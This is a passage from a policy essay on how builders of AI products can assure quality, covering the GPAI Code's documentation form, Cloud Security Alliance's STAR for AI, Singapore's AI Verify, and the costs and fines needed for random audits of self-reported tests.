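Shared templates make it easier to pass information along the supply chain. In its comments on the draft code, ACT, a trade group for app developers, asked the Commission for ready-made forms and clearer allowances for small firms (ACT, 2024). The final code includes a Model Documentation Form. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* explains that signatories must give the relevant information on the form to companies that build on their models, keep it up to date and retain it for at least ten years. A product builder can then copy basic facts about the model instead of researching them. The form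 is still a self-report, so it can't replace an audit of the developer.

Tiered schemes let product builders begin with self-assessment. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes one that starts with a questionnaire about security controls, followed by an automated check, and requires outside certification at the highest level. The Alliance says the automated check uses AI to score the company's answers, and a pass earns a badge. Because the check scores qualities such as completeness, a company could pass with thorough but false answers, so customers should not mistake the badge for an audit.

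Singapore's government offers product builders free tools for testing the software itself. It launched AI Verify in 2022 and made the toolkit open-source in 2023. A company runs the tests on its own computers, so it doesn't have to share confidential data. The original toolkit checks conventional prediction systems for fairness, robustness and how well people can explain their results, and combines these tests with questions about the company's procedures. A companion tool, Project Moonshot, tests applications built on large language models. AI Verify sets no pass mark and doesn't guarantee that a system is safe. It suits a small firm that wants to find its own mistakes, but a firm can run the tests repeatedly and publish only the best result.

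Random checks would make self-testing more trustworthy. Suppose 1,000 product builders report their own results, and a public body repeats the tests at 5% of them, at $50,000 each. The 50 checks would cost $2.5 million, or $2,500 per firm. But a firm that saves $40,000 by inventing its results has only a 5% chance of being caught, so a fine would have to exceed $40,000 ÷ 0.05 = $800,000 to remove the incentive. That is 40% of annual revenue for the $2 million firm. If the body checked 20% of firms, the share of readings that inspectors repeated in Gujarat, the fine would only have to exceed $200,000, but the checks would cost $10 million. A voluntary scheme can't impose fines. It can only remove a firm from its list, which will deter cheating if customers refuse to buy from unlisted firms.

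Checks should focus on the products that can do the most damage. A firm that sells a tool for drafting office emails could test its own product and face an occasional check. A 12-person company whose software ranks a million job applicants should have an outsider test it before large employers use it. Those employers can afford to share the cost.
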